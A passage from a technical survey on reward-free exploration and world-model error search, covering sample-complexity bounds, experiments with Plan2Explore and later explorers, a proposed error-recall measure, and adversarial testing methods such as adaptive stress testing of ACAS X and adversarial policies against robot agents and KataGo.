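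RF-Express needs about H³S²A/ε² episodes. For several years, the best known lower bound was smaller by a factor of H, so nobody had proved that this rate was optimal. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed the gap by constructing environments, with transition probabilities that can change from step to step, in which any algorithm needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes.

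They also sharpened the result on coverage. If an exploration policy maximises the sum of log μ(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, the coverage ratios of any other policy add up to at most SAH. If they added up to more, mixing in a little of the other policy would raise the sum of logarithms, which is already at its maximum. Computing the maximising policy requires knowing the transitions. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm approximates it by rewarding visits to rarely seen states and actions. It achieves the same bound up to logarithmic factors, excluding states and actions that its own exploration policy almost never visits.

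A bound on the total is much more informative than a bound on each ratio. Suppose the deployed agent follows one fixed path through a deterministic environment. In the running example, the ratios for its 20 steps add up to at most 10,000, so they average at most 500.

### A guarantee for planners that do not exist yet

The bound holds for every policy, so it does not depend on how the deployed planner finds its policy. A developer can replace a weak planner with one that searches a million times as many plans, and the guarantee will still apply if the environment and model stay the same. Ordinary testing gives no such guarantee, because tests of the weak planner's plans provide little evidence about plans it never found.

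The guarantee also limits the optimizer's curse. When RF-UCRL stops, every policy's predicted return is within ε/2 of its true return, including that of the policy the planner chooses, no matter how many candidates it compared. The model can underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one by at most ε/2 each, so the chosen policy's true return is at most ε below the best. If the planner fails to find the best plan in the model, its shortfall in predicted return adds to this bound, so a stronger planner improves the guarantee.

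The guarantee covers state visitation too. If a reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise, the return is the expected number of such visits. In the running example, the model predicts this number to within 0.1 for every policy, and dividing by the 20 steps gives the state visitation to within 0.005. The imagined states and the reached states can therefore differ only slightly, whichever policy the planner chooses.

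### What the guarantee costs

With a coverage ratio of 20,000, an explorer may visit a state-action pair only once in 40,000 episodes even though the deployed planner visits it in half of its episodes. A tester would then need about 120,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of at least one visit. The ratio is an upper limit, and few states in an ordinary environment are likely to come close to it. But a tester who doesn't know which states the deployed planner will visit has to allow for the worst case.

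Learning for every reward also takes about S times as many episodes as learning for one. An agent that knows the reward needs only one number for each state and action, the average value of the next state, while an agent preparing for any reward needs the probabilities of all S next states. Jin and colleagues proved that the extra episodes are unavoidable, using an environment where many states lead almost evenly to the same set of final states. Each small difference in these probabilities matters for some reward function, so the agent has to measure all of them.

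| What the agent must learn | Episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | 100 million |
| Any reward, with RF-Express | H³S²A/ε² | 10 billion |
| Any reward, with RF-UCRL | H⁴S²A/ε² | 200 billion |
| Any reward, with the algorithm of Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The rate for one known reward is a lower bound, and Ménard and colleagues have an algorithm that matches it when ε is very small. All these numbers describe the worst environment of a given size, and they omit large constants. With the constants from its proof and q = 0.1, RF-UCRL's limit in the running example is about 10¹⁶ episodes. RF-Express has a better rate but larger constants, so its limit is higher at this size.

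Stronger assumptions reduce the number of episodes a developer needs. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) proves that about S²A/ε² episodes are enough if the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward never exceeds 1. In the running example, with the same relative accuracy of 1 per cent, that is 500 million episodes. This number depends on the horizon only through logarithms, but it still includes the factor S².

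A developer with a list of possible tasks can sometimes avoid the extra factor of S. For a list of moderate length, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes. Ignoring constants, it needs fewer episodes than RF-Express only when ε is below 1/H, or 0.05 in the running example. It saves the whole factor of S only when ε is below about 1/(HS), or 0.0005, because the second term dominates at larger values of ε.

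### Testing the premises

The proofs rely on several conditions, and a search that breaks one of them can stop with a serious error still in the model.

These proofs assume finitely many states, few enough for the agent to visit each significant one many times. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so its visit counts stay at 0 or 1 and the bound never falls. The agent has to generalise from one state to similar ones, which requires an assumption about which states are similar.

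Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found one assumption that is strong enough. Suppose that the agent knows a function φ that describes each state and action with d numbers, and that all transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these numbers. About d³H⁶/ε² episodes are then enough, however many states there are. The explorer's reward is proportional to

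√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where the matrix Λ summarises the descriptions the agent has already seen. This is large when φ points in a direction that the data hardly cover, so it plays the role of 1/√n for states that the agent can't count. With d = 10 and the H and ε of the running example, the formula gives 1.6 trillion episodes, so the method is useful only when there are far too many states for a table.

If we make the weaker assumption that only the value of the best policy is linear in φ, and the transitions can be anything, exploration can require exponentially many episodes in H. Wang and colleagues constructed such environments, in which the agent moves left or right down a branching tree. One of the many final branches leads to a special state, where one of two actions earns the reward. Because φ doesn't reveal the branch, an explorer that runs fewer than 2^H/100 episodes (about 10²⁸ for H = 100)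 misses the special state at least nine times in ten. An agent that missed it can work out the branch once it receives the reward function, but still has to guess the final action.

In such a deterministic environment, an agent that sees rewards while exploring needs only a moderate number of episodes, so the difficulty comes from exploring without rewards. A developer who chooses features for how well they express values, rather than how well they describe the dynamics, therefore can't rely on a reward-free search. Ridel and Cohen cite a 2022 analysis of reward-free exploration with non-linear models, but their bounds apply only to finite state spaces.

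The error bounds must also be valid. If E is too high somewhere, the search wastes episodes there, but if it is too low, the search may stop before it finds an error. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues believe that Fiechter's 1994 bound was too low to guarantee his result, because his argument did not account for every estimate that could be unlucky. Disagreement in an ensemble is not an upper bound, since it can be close to zero where the models share a mistake.

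A table of counts can represent any set of transition probabilities, so its errors disappear with enough data, but a neural network may be unable to represent the true ones. If the delivery robot's model can predict only one outcome for a wet floor, it will still be wrong after a million visits, even though an error bound based on the number of visits will have fallen almost to zero. The same happens if the state leaves out something important, such as whether the building is locked for the night.

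The stopping rule depends on the largest error bound that any policy could accumulate. RF-UCRL computes this maximum exactly by working backwards through its table. An approximate planner may return a small total because it missed a policy with a large one. If the developer could prove that the planner always finds a policy whose total is at least half the maximum, halving the stopping threshold would restore the guarantee. In practice, sampling searches such as CEM have no such proof.

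The guarantee holds only in the environment that the agent explored. If someone closes the bridge afterwards, the old counts no longer describe the building. The guarantee also depends on the start states. If the deployed robot starts in some rooms up to k times as often as the explorer did, its coverage ratios can be up to k times as large. If it starts on a floor that the explorer could never reach, the guarantee does not apply there.

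The reward must stay between 0 and 1 at each step, which is easy to overlook in safety work. If the penalty for an accident is a thousand times the largest reward for an ordinary step, the developer must divide all the rewards by a thousand. To keep the same accuracy in the original units, ε must then be a thousand times smaller, which multiplies the number of episodes by a million. If ε is not reduced, the search may treat a state as insignificant even though a rare visit to it would be a disaster.

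A limited budget is less harmful than the other failures. RF-UCRL's bounds are valid after every episode, so a developer who has to stop early still knows how wrong any policy's predicted return could be, though the bound may be too large to be useful.

### Which premises Plan2Explore lacks

Plan2Explore is structured much like RF-UCRL, with the disagreement among its five networks in place of E, but it lacks most of what the proofs require.

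Its states are latent vectors computed from images, so it can't count visits. It also keeps retraining its encoder, so it has no fixed description φ in which the dynamics are known to be linear. No theorem converts its disagreement into a limit on the error in a return, and unlike RF-UCRL, it does not weight possible errors by how much reward can still be collected. Its networks may be unable to represent the true dynamics, and gradient training need not find the exploration policy with the highest total disagreement.

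A developer can keep the dynamics and start states the same by deploying the agent where it explored, but Plan2Explore has no stopping rule to certify the result. Low disagreement at the end of a run shows only that the five networks agree in the states its exploration policy reached.

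## What experiments show about models built by error-seeking agents

No theorem bounds the errors of a world model trained with Plan2Explore, so the evidence for such agents comes from experiments. In most of them, an agent explores without a task while its world model learns from the data it collects. Researchers then choose a task, train a policy for it inside the finished model, and measure how much reward the policy earns in the real environment. High reward suggests that the agent collected enough data about the states the policy reaches.

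### Plan2Explore's results on 20 tasks

In 2020, Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a one-legged robot hop. The agent saw only 64 × 64 images. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. After exploring, the agent received a reward function and used it to label its recorded experience. It then trained a network to predict the rewards, and trained a task policy entirely on imagined rollouts. The policy's performance is called zero-shot because the agent gathers no new experience for the task.

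Two of the other explorers used the same kind of world model, but one sought realised prediction error and the other acted at random. Dreamer received the task reward from the start. Each agent collected 3.5 million steps of experience. The highest possible score was 1,000.

| Task | Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | Prediction error | Random actions | Task reward (Dreamer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
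| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Reacher (hard) | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 889 | 766 | 966 |
| Walker stand | 331 | 459 | 302 | 656 |

Plan2Explore's average score was 81 per cent of Dreamer's, which Sekar and colleagues describe as almost matching it. A model trained on random actions reached 49 per cent, so seeking disagreement closed 63 per cent of the gap between random and reward-seeking data collection.

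The benefit varied greatly between tasks. Data from random actions was useless for learning to run, while data from Plan2Explore was enough to learn to run well. On quadruped walk, though, Plan2Explore scored a fifth as much as Dreamer. Of the 20 tasks, Plan2Explore did worse than random actions on four and worse than seeking prediction error on eight. With three seeds, some of these differences may be due to chance.

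Plan2Explore scored 911 on the walker's walking task and 331 on its standing task, a gap that is hard to explain by which states the explorer reached. Both tasks use the same body, the explorer knows nothing about either, and walking also requires staying upright. The low standing score probably comes from an unlucky run, or from the training of the reward predictor or the policy, rather than from missing data about upright postures.

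In a second test on eight tasks, the agent explored without the task reward for 1 million steps, then collected 150,000 more steps with it. Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps averaged 700. The exploring agents' scores jumped once they were given the reward, because they had previously earned it only by coincidence. They had probably spent little time in high-scoring states, but enough for the model to learn something about them, though the scores are only indirect evidence of this.

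### The cheetah test

Sekar and colleagues also asked whether a model trained for one task works for others. They used the cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and added running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward to the task of running forward. The running rewards rise with speed up to 10 metres per second, and the flipping rewards rise with rotation speed up to 5 radians per second.

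In one experiment, a Dreamer agent trained only on running forward, while Plan2Explore explored without rewards. At intervals during training, the researchers froze a copy of each agent's world model and trained a policy inside it for each of four tasks. Dreamer's model worked well for running forward. On the other three tasks, its policies did about as badly as those trained on random data, even for running backward, which uses the same legs on the same ground. Plan2Explore's model produced good policies for all four tasks and did better than Dreamer's on those three.

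A likely reason is that an agent rewarded for running forward soon collects mostly data on running forward. Its model has little evidence about other movements, but errors in predicting them don't hurt its performance until the task changes. An agent that seeks disagreement is rewarded for trying those movements too.

This is good evidence for using an error search when the developer doesn't yet know the task. But it comes from one body on flat ground, where the agent can begin to run or flip from almost any posture without first completing another step, such as opening a door. An agent that tries many movements there will soon produce crude versions of all four behaviours.

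### Twenty-four rewards and a harder environment

Keller and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind. They put all 24 of their exploration rewards into DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, so that the agents shared a planner and differed mainly in what they sought. The agents explored a suite of 25 control tasks for 1 million steps, using joint readings instead of images. They explored Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, for 5 million steps using images. In Craftax, the researchers also tried two other ways of training the world model.

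Each zero-shot score was divided by the score of an agent trained on the task reward. On the control suite, many of the exploration rewards reached 100 per cent. In Craftax, the best combination reached 51 per cent, and many rewards outside the curiosity family were no better than random exploration.

The control figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a method could fail on about six of the 25 tasks and still score 100 per cent. Results were uneven in a separate test with a robot arm in a kitchen. One of the 24 methods opened the microwave in every trial, but none could open the hinged cabinet, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of trials.

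Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, but two features of their comparison weaken this as evidence for seeking model errors. First, they rank each family by its best four methods. They had nine curiosity methods to choose from but only four that reward rarely seen states, so the curiosity family had more chances to include methods that scored well by luck. Second, the curiosity family includes methods that reward novelty without measuring the world model's errors. One of these, Never Give Up, multiplies a state's novelty within the current episode by its novelty over the agent's lifetime.

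Never Give Up gave the best result in Craftax when the agents could continue learning with the task reward. After 500,000 further steps, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. These figures leave out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, exploring first took more steps for a single task, so it is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the model.

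Simple rewards often beat more elaborate ones, and plain prediction error did well in Craftax without any further learning. Exploring for disagreement raised the score after adaptation by an average of 19.8 points across nine settings, with scores expressed as a percentage of the task-trained agent's. CIG, which discounts repeated disagreement, raised it by only 10.7 points, although it had outperformed Plan2Explore in its developers' own mazes.

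### Rewards behind long chains of steps

Many rewards in Craftax come at the end of a chain of steps. To make a stone pickaxe, the player needs stone, which it can mine only after it has collected wood, placed a table and made a wooden pickaxe. The player can't reach a state late in the chain if it has missed an earlier step in that episode.

Differences in how reliably agents complete each step compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a chain has six steps, and an agent trained on the task completes each with a probability of 0.95, so it reaches the end in 74 per cent of episodes. An explorer that completes each step with a probability of 0.5 reaches the end in only 1.6 per cent of episodes, about 47 times less often. The explorer may have visited most kinds of states in the game and still have very little data about the last stage.

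The explorer also has less incentive to finish the chain. The task reward includes each achievement along the way, but the explorer's reward for making a table fades as the models learn to predict the result and stop disagreeing. After that, the explorer makes a table only if it predicts that doing so will lead to something uncertain. Imagined rollouts in this study last 15 steps, so the explorer depends on a learned estimate of its reward for anything further away. If it never obtains a stone pickaxe, the reward predictor has no example of that achievement either, and the task policy cannot learn to seek it.

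Keller and colleagues instead suspect that DreamerV3's memory is too weak for long sequences of dependent steps. Images are unlikely to be the whole cause, since curiosity still worked well when they tested a simulated walker with images.

Keller and colleagues also froze the model after exploration and trained the task policy for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates. On the walker task, more updates helped across the whole range. In Craftax, going from 50,000 to 500,000 updates no longer raised the initial score, and the agent then learned much less from real experience. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar states well but represented the steps needed for further progress poorly, so extra training tied the policy to what the model already predicted well. Both explanations fit this result, since either too little data from the end of the chain or a weak memory would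 produce it.

We therefore can't infer from the 51 per cent how much of the chain the explorers covered. A more direct test would count how often they unlocked each achievement and compare those counts with the model's prediction errors just after each unlock. If the errors were large only where the counts were low, poor coverage would be the likelier cause.

### Errors where data are thin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied the link between coverage and error more directly. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics, for example when a Pong ball reappears in play after leaving the court. They built a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them, and kept the other ten for testing. The model follows Dreamer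 4's design and predicts each latent state by gradually removing noise from a random one.

They computed three error predictors from the model itself, without an ensemble:

- The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original. An imagined scene unlike the training images does not survive the round trip.
- The second measures how much the prediction keeps changing during the later steps of noise removal.
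- The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures how much the results vary.

Hansen and Wang divided each of the three numbers by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise them all. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each predictor had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the size of the model's real errors.

The link between model error and data coverage is less certain. Hansen and Wang mapped the training data and the first predictor's values for four tasks, and the values were highest at the thinly covered edges of the data. But the maps don't show the error itself. The three predictors scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at identifying rollouts that had diverged from reality, where 0.5 is chance. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93. The number of training frames for each task scored only 0.53, although a task can have many frames and still leave some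 of its states uncovered.

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence. In Hansen and Wang's training set, the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26 per cent of the data and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7 per cent. When the researchers continued training with equal sampling from every task, rollouts on held-out data improved by an average of 0.88 decibels on a measure of how closely the predicted images match the real ones.

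### Five ways to collect fifty episodes

Hansen and Wang then used the first predictor's error estimate as a reward. A CEM planner simulated candidate plans, and the agent executed the one with the highest predicted error. The researchers compared this with four other ways of collecting 50 episodes per task: doing nothing, acting at random, following an expert policy and letting a person play. They retrained the model on each dataset and tested it by using it to plan for the task reward.

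The table gives the results for the ten new tasks. Rollout quality is the improvement, in decibels, over a forecast that repeats the last real frame.

| New data | Rollout quality on expert runs | Rollout quality on human play | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +1.7 | +3.6 | 0.228 |
| Error-seeking planner | +2.7 | +3.4 | 0.325 |
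| Expert policy | +2.6 | +3.0 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +2.2 | +5.6 | 0.362 |
| All five datasets | +3.4 | +4.6 | 0.390 |

Hansen and Wang report that error-seeking data brought the model's score, measured before it saw any of the new tasks, to about 90 per cent of the score from expert or human data. The error-seeking data raised the score by 0.049, which is 57 per cent of the 0.086 gain from expert data.

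The column for expert runs is the closest test of coverage, because an expert visits the states that lead to reward. On these runs, the model built from error-seeking data predicted the images as well as the model built from expert data. Searching for errors can therefore cover the states that a reward-seeking policy visits well enough to halve or remove a gap in predictions, at least on average over these ten tasks.

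One possible reason for the lower task score is that the model built from error-seeking data learned less about the effects of actions. Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions in the expert runs and measured how much worse the predictions became. The error grew by a factor of 1.95 for the model built from expert data and 1.75 for the one built from error-seeking data. A planner compares actions, so it needs a model whose predictions depend on them. Expert data may also have given the planner better plans to start from, because its search began from a policy trained to imitate recorded actions.

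Two kinds of data improved the model's predictions but lowered the task score. Retraining on random actions raised rollout quality by about 16 decibels on expert runs, but the score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Retraining on data from doing nothing lowered the score further. These results agree with the argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that a model with small prediction error can still rank policies wrongly. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* reported a milder case in 2020. A model trained on a robot's curious exploration made significantly better predictions on control tasks than one trained on random exploration, but a CEM planner performed about equally well with either model.

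The task scores are also noisy because each averages three episodes per task. On ten tasks that the model already knew, data collected by doing nothing gave a score of 0.316, while all five datasets together gave 0.308. A difference of 0.037 between expert and error-seeking data could easily be due to chance.

### What the return after retraining leaves out

These experiments, like the earlier Plan2Explore-based work in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, all measure return after retraining, averaged over benchmark tasks. Developers who build models by exploration need this number, but a tester can learn much less from it about whether a search has found the errors that will matter in a model ready for deployment.

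The errors that retraining fixes may not be the ones the search found. New data about a storeroom may improve the model's predictions in the corridor, which raises the return even though the search never visited the corridor. A search may also find a serious error that one more round of training does not fix, in which case it earns no return for finding it.

An average return can also hide rare failures. A delivery robot that earns 97 per cent of the best possible reward might be slightly slow on every trip, or it might crash on 3 per cent of them. Averaging over tasks can likewise hide one where the model is useless, like the hinged cabinet in the robot kitchen.

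The return also depends on many things besides the model, such as the reward predictor, the policy's training and the planner's search budget, so it is hard to tell whether missing data caused a low return. The walker that could walk but apparently not stand is one example.

Error recall avoids these problems by keeping the model frozen. Run the reward-seeking planner and list the errors it runs into. Then run the error search on the same model and count how many of those errors it finds. With weights for the importance of each error,

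error recall = Σ wₑfₑ / Σ wₑ

where the sums run over the errors on the list, fₑ is 1 if the search has found error e and 0 if it hasn't, and wₑ is the weight. Suppose that in 1,000 deliveries the robot runs into a mispredicted glass door 300 times, a wet floor 50 times and a faulty lift twice. If the search finds the floor and the lift but misses the door, its recall is 67 per cent when every error counts equally. Weighted by frequency, it is 52/352, or 15 per cent.

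Researchers can report a high return without listing the model's errors, which is probably one reason they prefer it as a measure. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have evaluated world models mainly on task performance and much less on whether imagined rollouts depart from reality. They detect such departures in a frozen model but do not compare the errors that different planners reach.

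### The nearest existing measurements

No published study appears to measure error recall, or the overlap between the states that an error-seeking planner and a reward-seeking planner visit when both use the same frozen model. Several studies measure something similar.

Some experiments measure how much of the whole environment an agent covers. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) reports that its agent covered more of several mazes than other explorers, but a task policy may use only one path through a maze. Other experiments measure the model's error on data that no task policy produced. *Predictability-Based Curiosity-Guided Action Symbol Discovery* (2025) tested a curiosity-trained model on 2,400 randomly generated samples, where it had lower errors than two rival models. Bhaskara and Wang measured their model's error directly, but gave every learnable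 cell of the grid the same weight.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured errors on a planner's own plans. They measured how far from the goal each plan ended in the simulator and subtracted the distance the model had predicted. On 50 problems in PointMaze, a navigation task, this gap grew as a gradient-based planner refined its plans. With CEM the gap was practically zero, which agrees with the adversarial rate of zero that Tian and colleagues found for CEM on this task.

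Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of retraining the model. The first executed the gradient-based planner's plans in the simulator and trained on the real outcomes, so the new data came from states that the reward-seeking planner reached. The second made small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained on those. This error-seeking method let the gradient-based planner match or outperform the cross-entropy method (CEM) in a tenth of the time, while training on the planner's own plans did not improve its performance.

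The second method never executes the altered actions, so it does not discover any real errors, and its result supports searching by error less strongly than it first appears to. The method trains the model to predict the original next state even after the small change, which makes the predictions vary more smoothly with the actions. A gradient-based planner needs that smoothness to find good plans. The experiment therefore shows that data from the right states may not be enough to repair a planner, but it doesn't show which states an error search would reach.

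Hansen and Wang came closest to having the data needed to compare the states that error-seeking and reward-seeking planners reach. They ran both planners with pretrained models in the same simulators, and both used CEM, looked 32 steps ahead and replanned every 16 steps. They also mapped the positions visited by the error-seeking planner, an expert policy and human players in five tasks. But the maps leave out the reward-seeking planner, and they published no measure of overlap.

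### An experiment that would measure error recall

A direct test needs a frozen world model, a simulator and a planner whose score the researchers can replace. Several of the published models discussed here meet these requirements.

1. Choose a set of tasks and start states, and fix the planner's horizon and search budget.
2. Run the planner with the task reward and execute its plans in the simulator. Record every state and action, the model's prediction and the real outcome.
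3. Decide what counts as an error before looking at the search results. For example, count a prediction if its error is larger than 95 per cent of those on held-out training data and it changes which plan the planner prefers.
4. Group errors that have the same cause, using the simulator's record of where the agent and the objects are, so that one bad doorway does not count a hundred times.
5. Run the same planner from the same start states with an error reward in place of the task reward. Since the model is frozen, reduce the reward for errors the search has already found.
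6. Calculate error recall after 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes, both with equal weights and with weights for frequency and for the effect on the predicted return.

An error counts as found only if the agent took the relevant action during the search and observed an outcome that contradicted the model's prediction. Standing in front of the glass door does not reveal that the model predicts the robot will drive through it.

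Three baselines with the same number of real steps as the error search would help in interpreting the result. Random actions would show how much recall is possible without a directed search. A reward for visiting rarely seen states would show whether estimating the model's error improves recall over simply covering more states. The third baseline is a fresh batch of runs with the task reward. Some errors on the list appear only once, so even this batch won't find them all, and its recall is a realistic standard for the error search to meet.

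The researchers could use the same records to measure how much the two planners' visits overlap. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a related quantity, the concentrability coefficient, as the largest coverage ratio between the best policy and the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly from data alone, because the best policy is unknown. Here the researchers can run the deployed planner, so they only have to estimate how often it visits each region. If the states are continuous, they must divide the space into cells, and they should report the overlap for several cell sizes because larger cells produce more overlap.

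Researchers could then retrain a copy of the model on the data from each search and measure the return, as in the existing experiments. If searches with higher recall also produced higher returns, the many published returns would be better evidence about coverage.

The list of errors will still be incomplete. An error that the deployed planner meets once in 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000. If the error search finds an error that is missing from the list, the calculation counts it as irrelevant. Researchers could check each unlisted error by starting the reward-seeking planner near it and seeing whether its plans lead there.

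## Adversarial policies and the search for likely failures

Researchers test aircraft software, game-playing programs and world models with adversaries, which are optimisers rewarded when the system under test does badly. An adversary rewarded only for damage gains nothing from harmless errors, unlike a curious planner, which maximises a reward for world-model errors. Whether the deployed planner would run into the same failures depends on what the adversary controls and exactly what it is rewarded for.

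### What each adversary controls

| Search | What it controls | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tester | Disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise and the movements of pedestrians | A failure of the system, with more reward for a likelier one |
| Adversarial policy | Another agent in the same environment | Beating a trained policy |
| Input perturber | The numbers that go into a world model | A larger error in the model's next prediction |
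| Curious planner | The agent's own actions | Surprise, disagreement or expected information |

Stress testers and adversarial policies let the system under test choose its own actions, so they find failures in states the system reaches by itself. A curious planner controls the agent and may take it to states the deployed planner would never reach. A method that perturbs inputs doesn't act in the environment, so it can test a model on inputs no agent would produce. Schmidhuber's curious controllers were adversaries of their own world model, but they received no extra reward for finding harmful errors.

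### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any system fails under some sequence of events. An oncoming car, for example, can always swerve into our lane at the last moment. A search that earned reward only for failures might return thousands of cases like this, which say little about the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, p(xₜ | sₜ) its probability in state sₜ, and E the set of failure states. The search solves

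maximise Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the final state being in E

A reinforcement learner can't easily maximise a product under a constraint, so Lee and colleagues turn the problem into a sum of rewards:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance along the way
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the failure with the highest total is also the most likely one. The bonus must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a run without a failure. The distance d guides the search before it finds its first failure.

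Suppose the delivery robot crosses a windy yard, where gust strength follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Either one gust of strength 4 or four gusts of strength 1 in a row would tip the robot over. A gust of strength x lowers the log-likelihood by x²/2, so the single gust lowers it by 8 and the four smaller ones lower it by 2 in total. The search therefore selects the four gusts, which are e⁶ (about 400) times as likely.

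*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a version for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the search controls the pedestrian and the noise in the car's sensors. The reward subtracts each disturbance's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, instead of half the squared distance. In the windy yard, both failures would then have a penalty of 4, so the reward would no longer favor the likelier one.

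In the hall with five doors, stress testing would find the failure at the bridge, which the curious planners missed. The task planner takes the bridge and gets stuck without any disturbance, so this is the most likely failure. The search never reaches the storeroom, because the planner doesn't go there. However, it also misses the hatch, and it needs a simulator in which the bridge is closed.

### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

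Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and their turns and speed while they were following one. The pilots began to obey a first instruction five seconds after receiving it.

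The search could not access the software's internal state, so it could not save a promising moment and restore it later. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It explored sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising branches more often than others.

The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time. Lee and colleagues chose starting situations likely to lead to a near-collision, so these proportions are not accident rates.

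One of the three-aircraft failures shows the value of the likelihood term. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three can receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received an instruction to keep to the same climb rate and converged without gaining any vertical separation. This failure had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. The developers already knew about the coordination problem and were working on it.

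Other findings were less useful. In some, the pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards one it was about to pass. Lee and colleagues thought these sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their simulator implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots more careful. An inaccurate model of the disturbances therefore makes the likelihood term inaccurate too.

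A variant runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. With 2,700 starting situations in each direction, it found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with the older system, TCAS, and 39 that happened only with TCAS. A tester could adapt this to find optimistic errors in a world model by running the same plan in the model and in a simulator, and rewarding plans that succeed in the model but fail in the simulator. Lee and colleagues did not try this.

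Koren and colleagues note that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can get stuck on a failure that isn't the most likely one. Even if it finds the most likely failure, the total risk can be much higher than the probability of that failure. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and there are 10,000 others almost as likely, the system fails about once in a hundred runs.

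### Opponents that win without playing well

An adversarial policy doesn't need a model of ordinary disturbances. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies for simulated robots that compete in pairs in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), an early paper on the idea. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it with a reward for winning. A fixed victim is part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the opponent.

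In one game, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It had trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. This raised the runner's losses against a normal blocker from 47 to 78 per cent, but against the adversary the blinded runner won 99 per cent of games. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. It also produced patterns of activity in the runner's network that normal opponents did not.

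Unusual states alone did not reliably defeat the victims, though. Opponents that moved at random or lay still were also unlike anything the victims had trained against, but they won less than 1 per cent of blocking games and sumo matches. They won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs. A curious planner in the blocker's place would earn reward for any posture with unpredictable effects, and most of those postures would probably not stop the runner. Gleave and colleagues found the few that did because they rewarded the blocker according to the result of the game.

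### What happened with Go programs

The victims in that study were far from perfect players, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Although amateurs could beat the adversary, it won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to beat the best human players. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

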